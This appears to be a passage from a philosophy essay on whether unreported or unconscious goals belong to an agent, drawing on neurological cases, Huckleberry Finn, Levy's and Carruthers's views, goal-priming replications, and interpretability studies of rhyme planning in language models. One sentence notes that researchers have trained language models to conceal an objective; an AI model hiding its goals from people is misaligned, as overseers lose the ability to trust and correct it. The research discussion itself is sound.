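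This isolation raises the question of how intentions and motor representations come to match. If a woman intends to drink from the mug, it can't be an accident that her motor system represents grasping that mug and not the vase beside it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that a motor representation can partly determine the content of an intention. A tennis player may intend to hit the ball like *this*, where a motor representation determines which movement "this" refers to, so her intention doesn't have to describe the movement.

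Pacherie's answer involves several levels of intention. In Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), *Intentions*, a distal intention is a plan made in advance, such as to have coffee after lunch. A proximal intention applies the plan to the present situation, such as to start drinking from this mug. A motor intention specifies the movements in detail. Mylopoulos and Pacherie connect the levels through concepts of actions that a person knows how to perform. For example, a person's concept of grasping is linked to a stored outline of the movement, which the motor system adapts to the position and shape of the mug.

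A critic could object that this link between a concept and a movement is what needed explaining. Practice might partly explain it. By learning to grasp things on request, a child could come to connect the idea of grasping with the movements that achieve it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether states at the lowest level should count as intentions. Brozzo argues in *Motor Intentions* that some of these states violate the constraints on intentions but others satisfy them. A motor representation that can't enter into planning doesn't meet Bratman's account of intention, even if it represents an outcome.

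The isolation of motor representations can't explain the difference between Mrs GP's two hands, since it affects both. Even when she lifts a fork with her right hand, she can't use the representation of how her fingers will close as a premise. But her intention to eat helps determine which movement her right hand makes. On Della Sala's account, the sight of the ice cream determines what her left hand does, without any such intention.

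### Posting a card through an unseen slant

The case of a patient known as D.F. shows how much of an ordinary action can depend on information that the agent can't report. The British Psychological Society's *One brain* explains that carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her brain, leaving her unable to recognize objects by sight or tell apart even simple shapes.

The Royal Society of Biology's *Unconscious Vision* describes an early test in which an examiner held up a pencil. D.F. correctly said that it was yellow, but her guesses about its orientation were no better than chance. When she then reached for it, her hand turned to the correct angle on the way.

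Goodale, Milner and colleagues tested her more thoroughly. She was very poor at saying how a slot was oriented or showing its orientation with her hand, but she could post a card through it without error. She couldn't report how wide a block was, either in words or by holding her finger and thumb apart, but she opened them to the right width when she reached for it.

Goodale and Milner think that one visual pathway in the brain supports recognizing and describing objects, while another guides the hand, and that the patient D.F.'s brain damage mainly affected the first. Schenk (2012) challenges this in *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF*. He found that D.F. could no longer match her grip to an object's size when she couldn't feel the object. He thinks that touching an object at the end of each reach had helped her adjust her grip.

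Schenk's result concerns grasping and doesn't directly explain how D.F. turned a card to match a slot. If touch also guided her when she posted the card, her success would be weaker evidence for a separate visual pathway. The slot's orientation would still be information that helped her act and that she couldn't report. D.F. has been studied unusually closely, but she is only one patient, so her case can't show how often healthy people's movements depend on information they can't report.

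### Confined means and confined ends

D.F.'s goal of posting the card is her own. She understood what the experimenters wanted and could have explained it to someone else, or refused to do it. She couldn't report the slot's orientation, although her motor system used it to turn the card. Her case is therefore one of confined means, in which an agent pursues her own goal with the help of states that only one process can use.

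Mrs GP's case is different because the confined state seems to represent the end itself. Having the ice cream in her left hand serves no goal of hers, and she doesn't want it for its own sake. If every goal with confined means belonged to only part of an agent, people would have almost no goals of their own, since they can't report most of what guides their movements.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to give the agent a reason to drop her goal. If an experimenter told D.F. that the slot led to a shredder and the card was valuable, she would presumably stop trying to post it. Her motor system might still be able to match the card to the slot, but she would no longer use that ability to post the card. Mrs GP already had good reasons not to take her brother's ice cream, but her hand took it anyway.

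The man with the apple also kept going when he had reasons to stop, so failing this test doesn't show that a goal is confined. An observer also has to ask whether the goal shapes what the person says and does elsewhere. Mrs GP put the rest of her effort into opposing her hand, but nothing else the man did opposed his eating the apple.

A movement can also begin as a means to someone's own goal and then continue without serving it. MA willingly gripped the examiner's fingers because she had asked him to. When he wanted to let go, his hand kept gripping, and the grip itself may not have changed.

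## Goals people pursue without reporting them

In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is floating down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. The closer they get to the place where Jim will be legally free, the worse Huck feels, because he believes he is helping to steal Miss Watson's property. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but two armed men hunting runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck can't bring himself to tell them. He says the man is white, and when they decide to see for themselves, he begs them to come and help his sick father. They conclude, as he means them to, that the father has smallpox, and they hurry away.

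Jonathan Bennett introduced many philosophers to this episode in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). He sees it as a conflict between Huck's sympathy for Jim and the bad morality that Huck has learned.

The goal behind the movements of Mrs GP's left hand did almost nothing except move the hand. Huck's goal of protecting Jim, by contrast, keeps him from saying what he set out to say and leads him to tell a lie tailored to these particular men's fears. Yet if asked a minute earlier what he was trying to do, he would have said he was going to turn Jim in.

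While he is lying, Huck knows that he wants the men to stay away from the raft, but he doesn't think that protecting Jim is a good reason to lie. He therefore disavows his goal more than he hides it. The man who avoids his brother without knowing it is a clearer example of an unreported goal. He turns down a job in his brother's town because the rents are high, and he keeps forgetting to answer his brother's letters. If his wife asked whether he was avoiding his brother, he would sincerely say no.

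### The whole self

Philosophers call acting against one's better judgment akrasia. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call Huck's case inverse akrasia, because he does the right thing by acting against his judgment. In *Praise, blame and the whole self* (1999), they explain why he deserves credit for it.

Arpaly and Schroeder hold that an action expresses the agent's self to the extent that the motives behind it are integrated with the rest of her. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with her other deep attitudes. Many accounts treat actions that come from one part of the mind, such as reason, as more truly the agent's. Arpaly and Schroeder don't privilege any part, so an appetite can be as well integrated as a considered judgment. The better integrated the motive, the more praise the agent deserves for a good action and the more blame for a bad one.

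Suppose a woman with kleptomania steals a scarf she has no use for, even though she hates theft. Her urge to steal conflicts with most of what she cares about, so the theft reveals little about her. Now suppose a man regularly cheats his business partners but thinks of himself as honest. His greed fits with how he treats his tenants and his children, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's view the cheating expresses who he is, even if he sincerely says he is honest.

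Huck's concern for Jim also fits with other things he does. In the previous chapter, he plays a cruel trick on Jim, sees how much it has hurt him and apologizes, which a white boy in his world would find humiliating. But Steve Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw. In that part, Jim is a prisoner in a hut, and Tom Sawyer insists on an absurdly elaborate escape plan that keeps him there for weeks. Huck grumbles but goes along with it. If his concern for Jim's freedom were very deep, he would probably have objected more.

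Huck also eventually avows his goal. In chapter 31, he decides to help Jim escape again and accepts that he will go to hell for it. An example of a goal that the agent never avows would therefore have to use only the earlier chapters, or an imagined Huck who never makes this decision.

Arpaly and Schroeder's measure needs some adjustment before we can use it to decide whether a goal is the agent's own. It combines how deep a motive is with how little it conflicts with others, but a goal can conflict with someone's other goals because it is in close contact with them. Contact with the agent's other beliefs and goals is better evidence of ownership than a lack of conflict. For example, an addict's craving conflicts with her wish to keep her job because she has to plan around both. The craving is still her own, though the conflict may reduce how much she is to blame for what it leads her to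 do.

Speech plays no special role in measuring either global availability or integration. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, also separates reportability from integration. He grades belief-like states by how well they are integrated with other states, how easily the person can report them and how accessible they are to consciousness. In his classification, implicit beliefs are ones that guide action and that the person hasn't put into words but could if the occasion arose.

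Many goals go unreported only because nobody asks about them, such as the destination of a driver who is alone in her car. People also deliberately hide some goals, and researchers have trained language models to conceal an objective in a similar way. A man who avoids his brother without realizing it differs from both cases, because he couldn't report his goal even if someone asked and he was willing to answer.

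### Levy's argument for broadcast

Neil Levy would deny that this man's avoidance expresses what he stands for. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's page on Levy's 2014 book, *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, he holds that people are responsible for the moral significance of their actions only when they are conscious of the facts that give the actions this significance. He thinks the actions express who they are as moral agents only under the same condition. Levy uses "consciousness" to mean information that affects what someone does and that they can report, as Volkov explains in *The "Consciousness Thesis" and Moral Responsibility in Neil Levy's Research* (2016).

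Levy relies on global workspace theory, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An action expresses an agent's evaluative stance only if she can assess it in the light of her attitudes as a whole person.
2. Many separate processes in her brain contribute to these attitudes, so she can check a fact against them only if information about it reaches those processes.
3. Only the global workspace spreads information that widely.
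4. Information in the workspace is conscious.
5. An action therefore expresses her evaluative stance only if she is conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance.

One of Levy's examples is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove 23 kilometers to his in-laws' house, stabbed his mother-in-law to death and strangled his father-in-law unconscious. Parks was presumably sleepwalking. Levy thinks that learned action scripts guided him, much as habits may have guided Penfield's driver during her seizure. Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop. The philosopher Gregg Caruso agrees with Levy that Parks could not assess his actions against his own attitudes, and that the attack therefore did not express his evaluative agency.

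Huck, by contrast, is conscious that Jim trusts him, that the men would capture Jim, and that he is lying to them. He can also easily check these facts against his other attitudes, since he feels guilty about helping Jim both before and after he lies. If Levy requires only that Huck be conscious of the facts that make his action right, Huck meets the requirement.

Volkov describes a more demanding requirement, under which behavior is integrated only if a conscious understanding of its moral aspects guides it. Huck fails this requirement because he consciously misunderstands the moral aspects of what he does. But the case of Parks supports only the less demanding requirement. Parks could not compare what he was doing with anything he cared about. Huck does make the comparison, and he acts on his friendship with Jim although he thinks he shouldn't. He is mistaken about which of his attitudes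 should prevail, but that doesn't mean they played no part in what he did.

The man who avoids his brother is harder for Arpaly and Schroeder to explain. Suppose he believes he forgave his brother years ago. He has never compared this belief with his aim of avoiding him, because he doesn't know he has that aim. If he found out, he might be ashamed and decide to visit his brother. Levy can say that the aim has lasted only because the man has never checked it against his other attitudes, so it is a poor guide to where he stands.

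But the aim does interact with some of his other attitudes. It affects what he thinks of trains and rents, and it ends when he hears that his brother has moved abroad. If all this can happen without the aim entering the workspace, step 3 needs qualification. The news about his brother may have to be broadcast to affect the aim, but the aim itself doesn't have to be.

Levy could reply that the man has no such aim, only a dislike of anything that reminds him of his brother's town. Someone could test this by inviting him to a cousin's wedding in a city he likes and mentioning later that his brother will be there. If he then backs out, citing a deadline at work, a dislike of the town can't explain it. He might still simply dislike thinking about his brother and turn away from any reminder of him. To rule this out, his cousin could tell him that his brother is coming on Saturday but will miss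 the dinner on Friday. If he accepts for Friday and declines for Saturday, he is keeping track of where his brother will be.

*Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, raises a different objection. If an unconscious attitude includes a morally objectionable stance toward other people, it reflects badly on the agent's character and could represent her real self, even though she has never consciously considered it. This is plausible for an attitude that affects many of her choices, but less so for one that affects only how quickly she presses a button in an experiment. The objection therefore depends on how widely the attitude affects her behavior, which can't be determined from its content alone.

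The review also describes Levy's separate argument about control, which is that an agent can't currently modify her unconscious attitudes, so neither these attitudes nor the resulting actions are likely to change in response to reasons. The man who avoids his brother partly fits this description. He can't argue himself out of an aim he doesn't know he has, and an apology from his brother might not weaken it. But news of where his brother will be can still change what he does. This may be too little control to make him responsible for hurting his brother. For the aim to be his own, though, it only needs to be integrated enough to be more than the output of a single routine.

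### Can a word puzzle give people a goal?

The man and his brother are imaginary, but psychologists have tested whether real people pursue goals without being aware of them. *The Automated Will* (Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues, 2001) reported five of the best-known experiments. The experiments used priming, in which people see words or pictures meant to affect what they do later without their noticing the influence.

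In the first experiment, 78 people began by searching for words hidden in a grid of letters. One group's words included "win", "compete" and "succeed", while the other group's were neutral, such as "ranch", "carpet" and "river". Everyone then searched more grids for words on a theme such as food or colors. The group that had seen the achievement words found more words in these later grids. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, estimate the difference at about 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change in the procedure.

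The achievement words might only have made the idea of achievement more active for a while, without giving people a goal, in which case the effect should fade. A goal should stay active, or even get stronger, until the person achieves it. Bargh and colleagues therefore had some people draw their family tree for five minutes between the two tasks. The delay more than doubled the effect of the words on performance.

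Two other experiments looked for behavior typical of someone with a goal. In the first, people were making words from letter tiles when the experimenter told them over an intercom to stop. A hidden camera showed that 57 percent of those who had seen achievement words carried on, compared with 22 percent of the others. In the second, the experimenters interrupted a similar task and then let people choose between returning to it and rating cartoons, which most people would enjoy more. Of those who had seen achievement words, 66 percent returned to the task, compared with 32 percent of the others.

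In the remaining experiment, people who had seen words about cooperation returned more fish to a shared lake in a fishing game. Afterward, participants rated how committed they had been to cooperating. The ratings matched behavior among people the experimenters had told to cooperate, but not among those who had only seen the words.

### The failed replications

Harris and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 106 students and analyzed the results of 98. Each student drew a folded and sealed puzzle from a box and solved it alone, so the experimenter couldn't know which words the student had seen. In the later puzzles, the students who had seen achievement words found an average of 17.8 of the 30 words, and the others found 19.4. The difference was opposite to the prediction and not statistically significant.

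Harris and colleagues then added the five-minute delay and analyzed the results of 66 students. The achievement group averaged 19.28 words and the others averaged 19.29. If the true effect were as large as in the original experiment, these two studies would have had 93 and 80 percent chances of detecting it. But if it were only 0.2 standard deviations, each would have had less than a 20 percent chance. When they combined their first result with the original one, they got an average effect of 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.46.

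John Bargh suggested that the experimenter's absence from the room might explain the difference. Harris and colleagues replied that other researchers had reported priming effects over the internet, where no experimenter is present. They also pointed out a possible flaw in the original design, which apparently used only one first puzzle for each group. If one group's puzzle had more diagonal words, for instance, it might have given that group better practice for the later puzzles. Harris and colleagues used five layouts for each group.

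Harris and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on cooperation, persistence and returning to an interrupted task. But other well-known priming results have also been hard to replicate. Harris and colleagues mention nine experiments, with a total of 475 people, in which David Shanks and colleagues tested whether thinking about professors improves performance on a general knowledge test and found no such effect.

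### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are more favorable. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 352 effects of words connected with an action or goal. It found an average effect of about 0.35 standard deviations and concluded that journals' preference for positive results had biased this average only minimally. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average of 0.37. Some of the studies used primes that don't name a behavior, such as pictures of money.

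The disagreement is mostly about whether the studies in these averages are a fair sample. If researchers publish the experiments that find an effect and leave the others unpublished, the average will be too high, and adding more studies selected the same way won't correct it. The psychologist Daniël Lakens criticized Weingarten and colleagues for using outdated methods to detect this bias. Dai and colleagues used newer methods, and their estimate remained stable. But statistical corrections depend on assumptions about which results are missing.

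Preregistration is a more direct safeguard, because researchers who describe their hypothesis and analysis in advance can't choose them to fit the data. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 246 money-priming effects that found significant effects in both published and unpublished studies, but not in preregistered ones. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) reports problems with studies outside the laboratory too.

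Incidental words may sometimes have a small effect on behavior, but the large effects in the original experiments seem unreliable. The findings about persistence and cooperation are especially uncertain because they come from the same paper as the result that Harris and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

One pattern in the meta-analyses does seem to come from goals. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects when people valued the primed behavior or goal more. Dai and colleagues found that lowering the value of a behavior weakened the effect, but only for primes that named a behavior or goal. Adams and Dickinson's rats similarly pressed a lever less once they had learned to dislike the pellets. But this evidence depends on the quality of the underlying studies, and we can infer little from a link with value about how many processes could use the goal.

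### Would the effects show flexible pursuit?

Even if every result from 2001 were correct, finding more words in a puzzle would be weak evidence of a flexible goal, because anything that made people try harder would have the same effect. Returning to an interrupted task is better evidence, because people had to give up something more attractive to do it. Carrying on after the order to stop is ambiguous. It shows persistence, but also that new information did not change what people were doing, as when MA's hand kept its grip after he had decided to let go.

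An experimenter could test for flexibility by making the usual means useless, for example by giving people a grid with hardly any words in it and leaving other grids in a tray across the room. If the achievement words had given people the goal of doing well, they might fetch another grid or ask whether this one was a mistake. If the words had only made them search harder, they would keep searching the same grid.

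It is also unclear whether participants in these experiments could report their goals. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* (2019) explains that in "unconscious priming" people don't notice a prime's influence, though they may be fully conscious of the prime itself. Someone who has just circled the word "succeed" may know that she is trying hard to do well without knowing why. Harris and colleagues asked their students afterward what the experiment was about and whether one task had affected another. A student could answer no to the second question and still be able to report her goal. The ratings in the fishing game address this problem more directly, but they could also match behavior poorly because people only vaguely remembered how hard they had tried.

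The experiments therefore don't establish that people flexibly pursue goals they can't report. They don't rule it out either, because a word puzzle is a weak influence compared with years of resentment toward a brother.

### Carruthers's objection

Peter Carruthers's view also challenges the requirement that a goal be broadcast before it can be the agent's own. He accepts global workspace theory, but in *The Centered Mind* (2015) he argues that the workspace contains only sensory-based contents, such as perceptions, mental images and inner speech. Concepts can enter as part of these, as when someone sees a distant shape as a bus. In his view, judgments, decisions and goals never enter the workspace but operate in the background, partly by directing attention to particular sensory contents.

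Carruthers bases this largely on research into attention and working memory, the system that holds information in mind for a short time. He argues that contents enter the workspace only through attention, and that attention acts on sensory areas of the brain. People seem to hold things in working memory the same way, for instance by silently repeating a phone number or picturing a room. He finds no good evidence of a second workspace for thoughts that have no sensory form.

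Inner speech seems to be a counterexample. A woman says to herself, "I'll take the train", and apparently becomes conscious of her decision. Carruthers replies that a decision settles what to do without any further reasoning about whether to do it. The sentence can't settle this by itself, because she has to interpret it, and it will lead her to the station only if she also wants to do what she has told herself she will do. He concludes that she is conscious of a sentence that expresses a decision, or helps to cause one, but not of the decision itself.

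If Carruthers is right, no intention is ever broadcast. This includes the driver's goal of getting home, even if she pictures her house or tells herself that she'll be there by seven. A strict broadcast condition would then imply, absurdly, that nobody has any goals of their own, and it could not distinguish the driver's goal from the one guiding Mrs GP's hand.

Levy's argument is less vulnerable because he requires people to be conscious of certain facts, and they can become conscious of facts through what they see, hear or say to themselves. Parks lacked this kind of information. Parks's case would look the same even if goals were never conscious.

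### Ways of keeping a broadcast condition

A defender of the strict condition can reject Carruthers's account of the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache's 2001 version includes brain circuits for planning movements, evaluating things and remembering the past, as well as for perception. If these circuits can broadcast contents of their own, goals may be among those contents. Carruthers would say that people notice only the images and words these circuits produce. The dispute is partly about how to interpret experiments on working memory, and ideally we could say who owns a goal without waiting for psychologists to settle it.

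Another option is to let a broadcast image or sentence stand in for the goal. The driver's goal produces the sentence "I'll be home by seven", which her planning and speech can use. The philosopher Keith Frankish gives inner speech an even larger role. He thinks people can make a decision by committing themselves to what they say in inner speech, even if they keep the commitment only because of background attitudes.

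Letting a sentence stand in for the goal works for ordinary plans, but it makes ownership depend on how well people put their goals into words. The man who avoids his brother tells himself that the train is too expensive, so he plans around the wrong goal. A sentence can also be accurate without coming from the goal in the right way. Mrs GP, for example, can state her hand's goal because she has watched the hand. For the sentence to count, the goal would have to produce it without the person first observing her own behavior, and Carruthers doubts that people know even their ordinary intentions this way.

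Alternatively, the condition could require only that a goal influence what is broadcast. This fits Carruthers's account, in which goals direct attention. When the bridge is closed, the driver's goal makes her notice the detour signs and remember another bridge upstream. Once she is conscious of the signs and the other bridge, she can talk about them and use them in planning. The goal affects these processes although none of them receives the goal itself.

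The condition is too easy to meet if it requires only that a goal influence what is broadcast. The feverish patient's temperature target makes her feel cold, and Mrs GP can hardly think of anything else while her hand is grabbing the ice cream. A better version requires that the goal tend to bring to mind whatever is relevant to achieving it, and that what comes to mind can change how the agent pursues it. The temperature target doesn't make the patient think of ways to reach 39 degrees, and the hand's goal doesn't make Mrs GP consider where else she could get ice cream.

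Huck's goal meets this version easily. He needs to keep two men away from a raft, and he thinks of an illness that will frighten them. The goal of the man who avoids his brother may meet it too. An invitation makes him think of the fare, the deadline at work and his bad back, and if his wife offers to pay for the ticket, he moves on to the deadline. He never thinks of his aim as an aim, but it affects which considerations occur to him and leads him to another when one stops working.

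If he behaved like this in enough different situations, we could reasonably call the aim his own. It would still fall short of an intention in Bratman's sense, because he can't ask his wife to make excuses for him or decide that seeing his brother once a year would be bearable. He may even book a vacation in the country his brother has just moved to, then find a week before the flight that he is too busy to go.

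## The rhyme word Claude plans before writing the line

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could start the second line with no ending in view and pick a rhyming word when it gets there, or it could choose the word first and write a line that leads up to it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, to see which it does. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

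The team used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that re-describes the model's activations in terms of about 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each stands for a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku end the line with other rhyming words much more often, and the earlier words changed too. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the new lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit". It no longer contains the phrase "like a starving", which calls for an animal.

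Lindsey's team could also inject a word from another poem. When they injected "green", Haiku ended its line with "green" even though it didn't rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. The team then returned to the carrot couplet, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" at one token at a time. The ending changed only when they intervened at the newline, which is hard to explain if Haiku chooses its rhyme at the last moment.

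Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the team gave no figure for how strongly they injected these features. The team also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. Because both the model and the transcoder are proprietary, nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the whole experiment on Haiku.

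### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar experiment using the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, on average across contexts. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in J-space, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming", and the line ended in "morning light".

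The planned word is in J-space. So was the unspoken "spider" in a model that changed its answer about legs when "spider" was replaced with "ant". The plan is therefore in a form that the model can use for speech and for at least some reasoning.

The example is a single couplet, though. The researchers also made the swap at every token, so it doesn't show where the model stores the plan. The change from "coming" to "morning" also has a simpler explanation. "Morning" and "light" often occur together, so an active representation of light might make "morning" more likely even without any planning.

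Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, addressed the same worry in a simpler case. They gave models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. To test whether these features push toward "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen boosted them while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the "accountant" features seem to work partly through other features that select the article. The same test on "light" would show whether it also influences "morning" through other features.

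### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 85 lines with one rhyme and over 85 lines with another, then added the difference between the averages at a single token near the end of the first line. The models then usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. For example, Google's Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan this way.

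But steering worked most reliably at the last word of the first line. Changing the activation there may only change the information the model later uses to choose a rhyme, and it could retrieve that information at the very end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found something close to this in Qwen-3 models. These models start the second line with little planning, then retrieve the sound they have to match from the end of the first line as they near the end of the second.

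When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for ordinary rhymes. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. They therefore conclude that these models do forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word, but little backward planning, in which it also causes words that prepare for the later one.

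Maar and colleagues do report backward planning. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. The models produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance. The two results may be compatible if models plan only a word or two ahead. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for "night" that became active just before the model wrote "in the night".

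In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the two possible locations separately. They ran a model on a line ending in, say, "fright", and replaced its activations at one token with those from a run on the same line ending in "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the newline |
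|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the newline. In its early layers, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme, but around layer 30 of 62 this control passed to the newline. Five attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, accounted for most of the transfer. Probes could read the coming rhyme word from the newline in the largest model of all three families, but in Qwen and Llama that information had almost no effect. The percentages come from only five pairs of lines. Ma and Rui measured the rhyme itself, so the percentages don't show that Gemma-3-27B shapes the rest of the line to fit it.

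Jacopin's results are negative. He tested four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. With three of them, he injected a word at the newline and let the model write the whole line. In one set of runs with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples but had no lasting effect on the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the rhyme the poem already called for.

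The transcoder might have missed the real plan, so Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The line took the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. He could run this test only on Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin presents his findings as a limit on where the Haiku result holds, not a refutation, since Haiku is far larger than any of his models.

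### What can use the planned word?

The model uses the planned word in at least one kind of reasoning, or something like it. To end on "rabbit", Haiku has to find words that lead up to a rabbit, much as someone who has to be in Lyon by noon works back to a morning train. But these experiments don't show the model using the word as a premise for anything outside the line, such as concluding from "fight" that its poem is getting too grim for a child. Other contents of J-space do serve several purposes, so it is reasonable to expect the same of "fight". For example, swapping France for China there can change a model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

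The model eventually writes the word, but this carries out the plan without reporting it. The lens shows that "fight" is in a format the model could put into words before it writes the word. This doesn't establish whether the model would name the word if asked.

The evidence that the planned word affects other behavior is even weaker. The model outputs each word of the second line separately, but writing the line is one activity. The planned word would affect other behavior if, for example, the model also chose a darker title for the poem because it planned to end the line with "fight".

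A different first line leads to a different planned rhyme, which shows that other information can affect how the plan arises but leaves open whether it can lead the model to revise a plan it already has. The swaps don't settle this either, because a researcher who replaces "fight" with "light" changes the plan directly instead of giving the model a reason to prefer "light".

### The word and the rhyme

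A poet who plans to end a line with "fight" usually chooses the word as a means of completing the couplet, and she can use "light" if her editor objects. D.F. posted a card through a slot whose slant she couldn't report. Posting the card was her own goal, even though only her motor system could use the slant. Likewise, completing a rhyme could be a model's own goal even if only its line-writing could use the planned word.

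Some of the Haiku results suggest that such an aim exists. When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model used "habit" instead, as we would expect if it still aimed to rhyme after losing one way of doing so. But "habit" was already active at the newline. It might have been the next strongest candidate and become the strongest once "rabbit" was suppressed, without any state that represented a completed rhyme as an outcome.

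The injection of "green" points the other way, because Haiku wrote toward a word that spoiled the couplet. If it was choosing words for the sake of the rhyme, it should have had some tendency to reject this one. But the injection may have been too strong for such a tendency to show. A researcher could test this by injecting rhyming and non-rhyming words at gradually increasing strengths. If the non-rhyming words had to be injected more strongly before Haiku wrote toward them, then it would have some tendency to reject them.

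### Plan, prediction or association?

Calling "fight" a plan goes beyond what the lens shows. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing more than which concepts are active in it. If the concept of war is active, the system might represent that a war has begun or that it hasn't. If it represents that a war has begun, it might believe this, want it, or merely suppose it to see what would follow. Philosophers call belief, desire and supposition propositional attitudes.

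Intention is one of these attitudes. Someone who intends to eat lunch soon has the attitude of intending toward the proposition that she eats lunch soon. Similarly, a plan for the couplet would be an intention that the line end in "fight". The lens shows only the word, which might be there for reasons other than an intention.

The representation of "fight" might come from association, since a first line about soldiers could activate it even in a news report. A researcher could test this by replacing "night" with "evening", which doesn't rhyme with "fight", and checking whether "fight" stays as strong. Ma and Rui's results make association a less likely explanation for rhyme words in general. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. At the newline of a couplet, the probes did far better at predicting the rhyme word, which was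 also about eight tokens away on average.

Prediction is harder to rule out. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read the coming numbers from the model's activations, but the model wouldn't need to plan anything. They therefore require the representation of a planned word to cause the model to write the words that prepare for it. Yet a prediction might do that too. If a model predicts that a line will end in "light", it will also give "morning" a higher probability just before that, and so be more likely to write it.

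Plans and predictions lead to different behavior when something goes wrong. If a train to Lyon turns north, a passenger who only expected to reach Lyon will stop expecting it, but one who is determined to get there will look for a connection. To test the model, a researcher could let it write "Prepared to" and then force the next word to be "bake". If "fight" was only a prediction, its representation should weaken once the line is about baking. If it was a plan, the model might still work the word in by writing "Prepared to bake before the fight". Or it might give up the word but keep the rhyme, as a poet would, by writing "Prepared to bake till morning light".

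If the model returns to a rhyme after many different interruptions, the state responsible functions as a goal, even if a skeptic could say that the model was only predicting what a poet would write. Chalmers expects that familiar attitudes such as belief and desire may need refining before they explain AI systems well. A state that both predicts an ending and brings it about may not be clearly a belief or a desire.

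### A list without grammar

The lens might sometimes also reveal a model's attitude toward what it represents. When researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange", but also "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". The model seemed to represent both the fruit and the act of thinking about it. If "rhyme" or "ending" appeared alongside "fight", that would be some evidence of a plan.

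It would be limited evidence, because a lens readout is a flat list of words with scores. A list containing "soldier", "fears" and "king" doesn't show who fears whom. J-space, as defined, has the same limitation. Each word has its own vector, and a point in J-space is a weighted sum of a small number of these vectors, typically no more than 25. The order of addition doesn't change the sum, so nothing in it marks the soldier as the one who is afraid.

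The model as a whole could still represent who fears whom. It might keep the soldier at one token and the king at another, or store their roles outside J-space, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The researchers say the lens captures the workspace only approximately. To look for roles, they could give a model the sentence "The soldier fears the king", swap the two nouns in J-space at their respective tokens, and ask who is afraid. If the answer changed from the soldier to the king, each noun would be filling a role that something else assigns. A series of such swaps would begin to show whether these contents recombine as Evans's generality constraint requires.

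A plan for a rhyme needs at least a little structure linking the word to its position, since the word has to go at the end of the line. Haiku evidently has such a link, because when "green" is injected, the model doesn't write it until the line is nearly over. When "around" was injected into Gemma 2 2B, the model wrote it immediately. The two models may have had the same kind of content active at the newline, but in Gemma it caused the model to write the word next.

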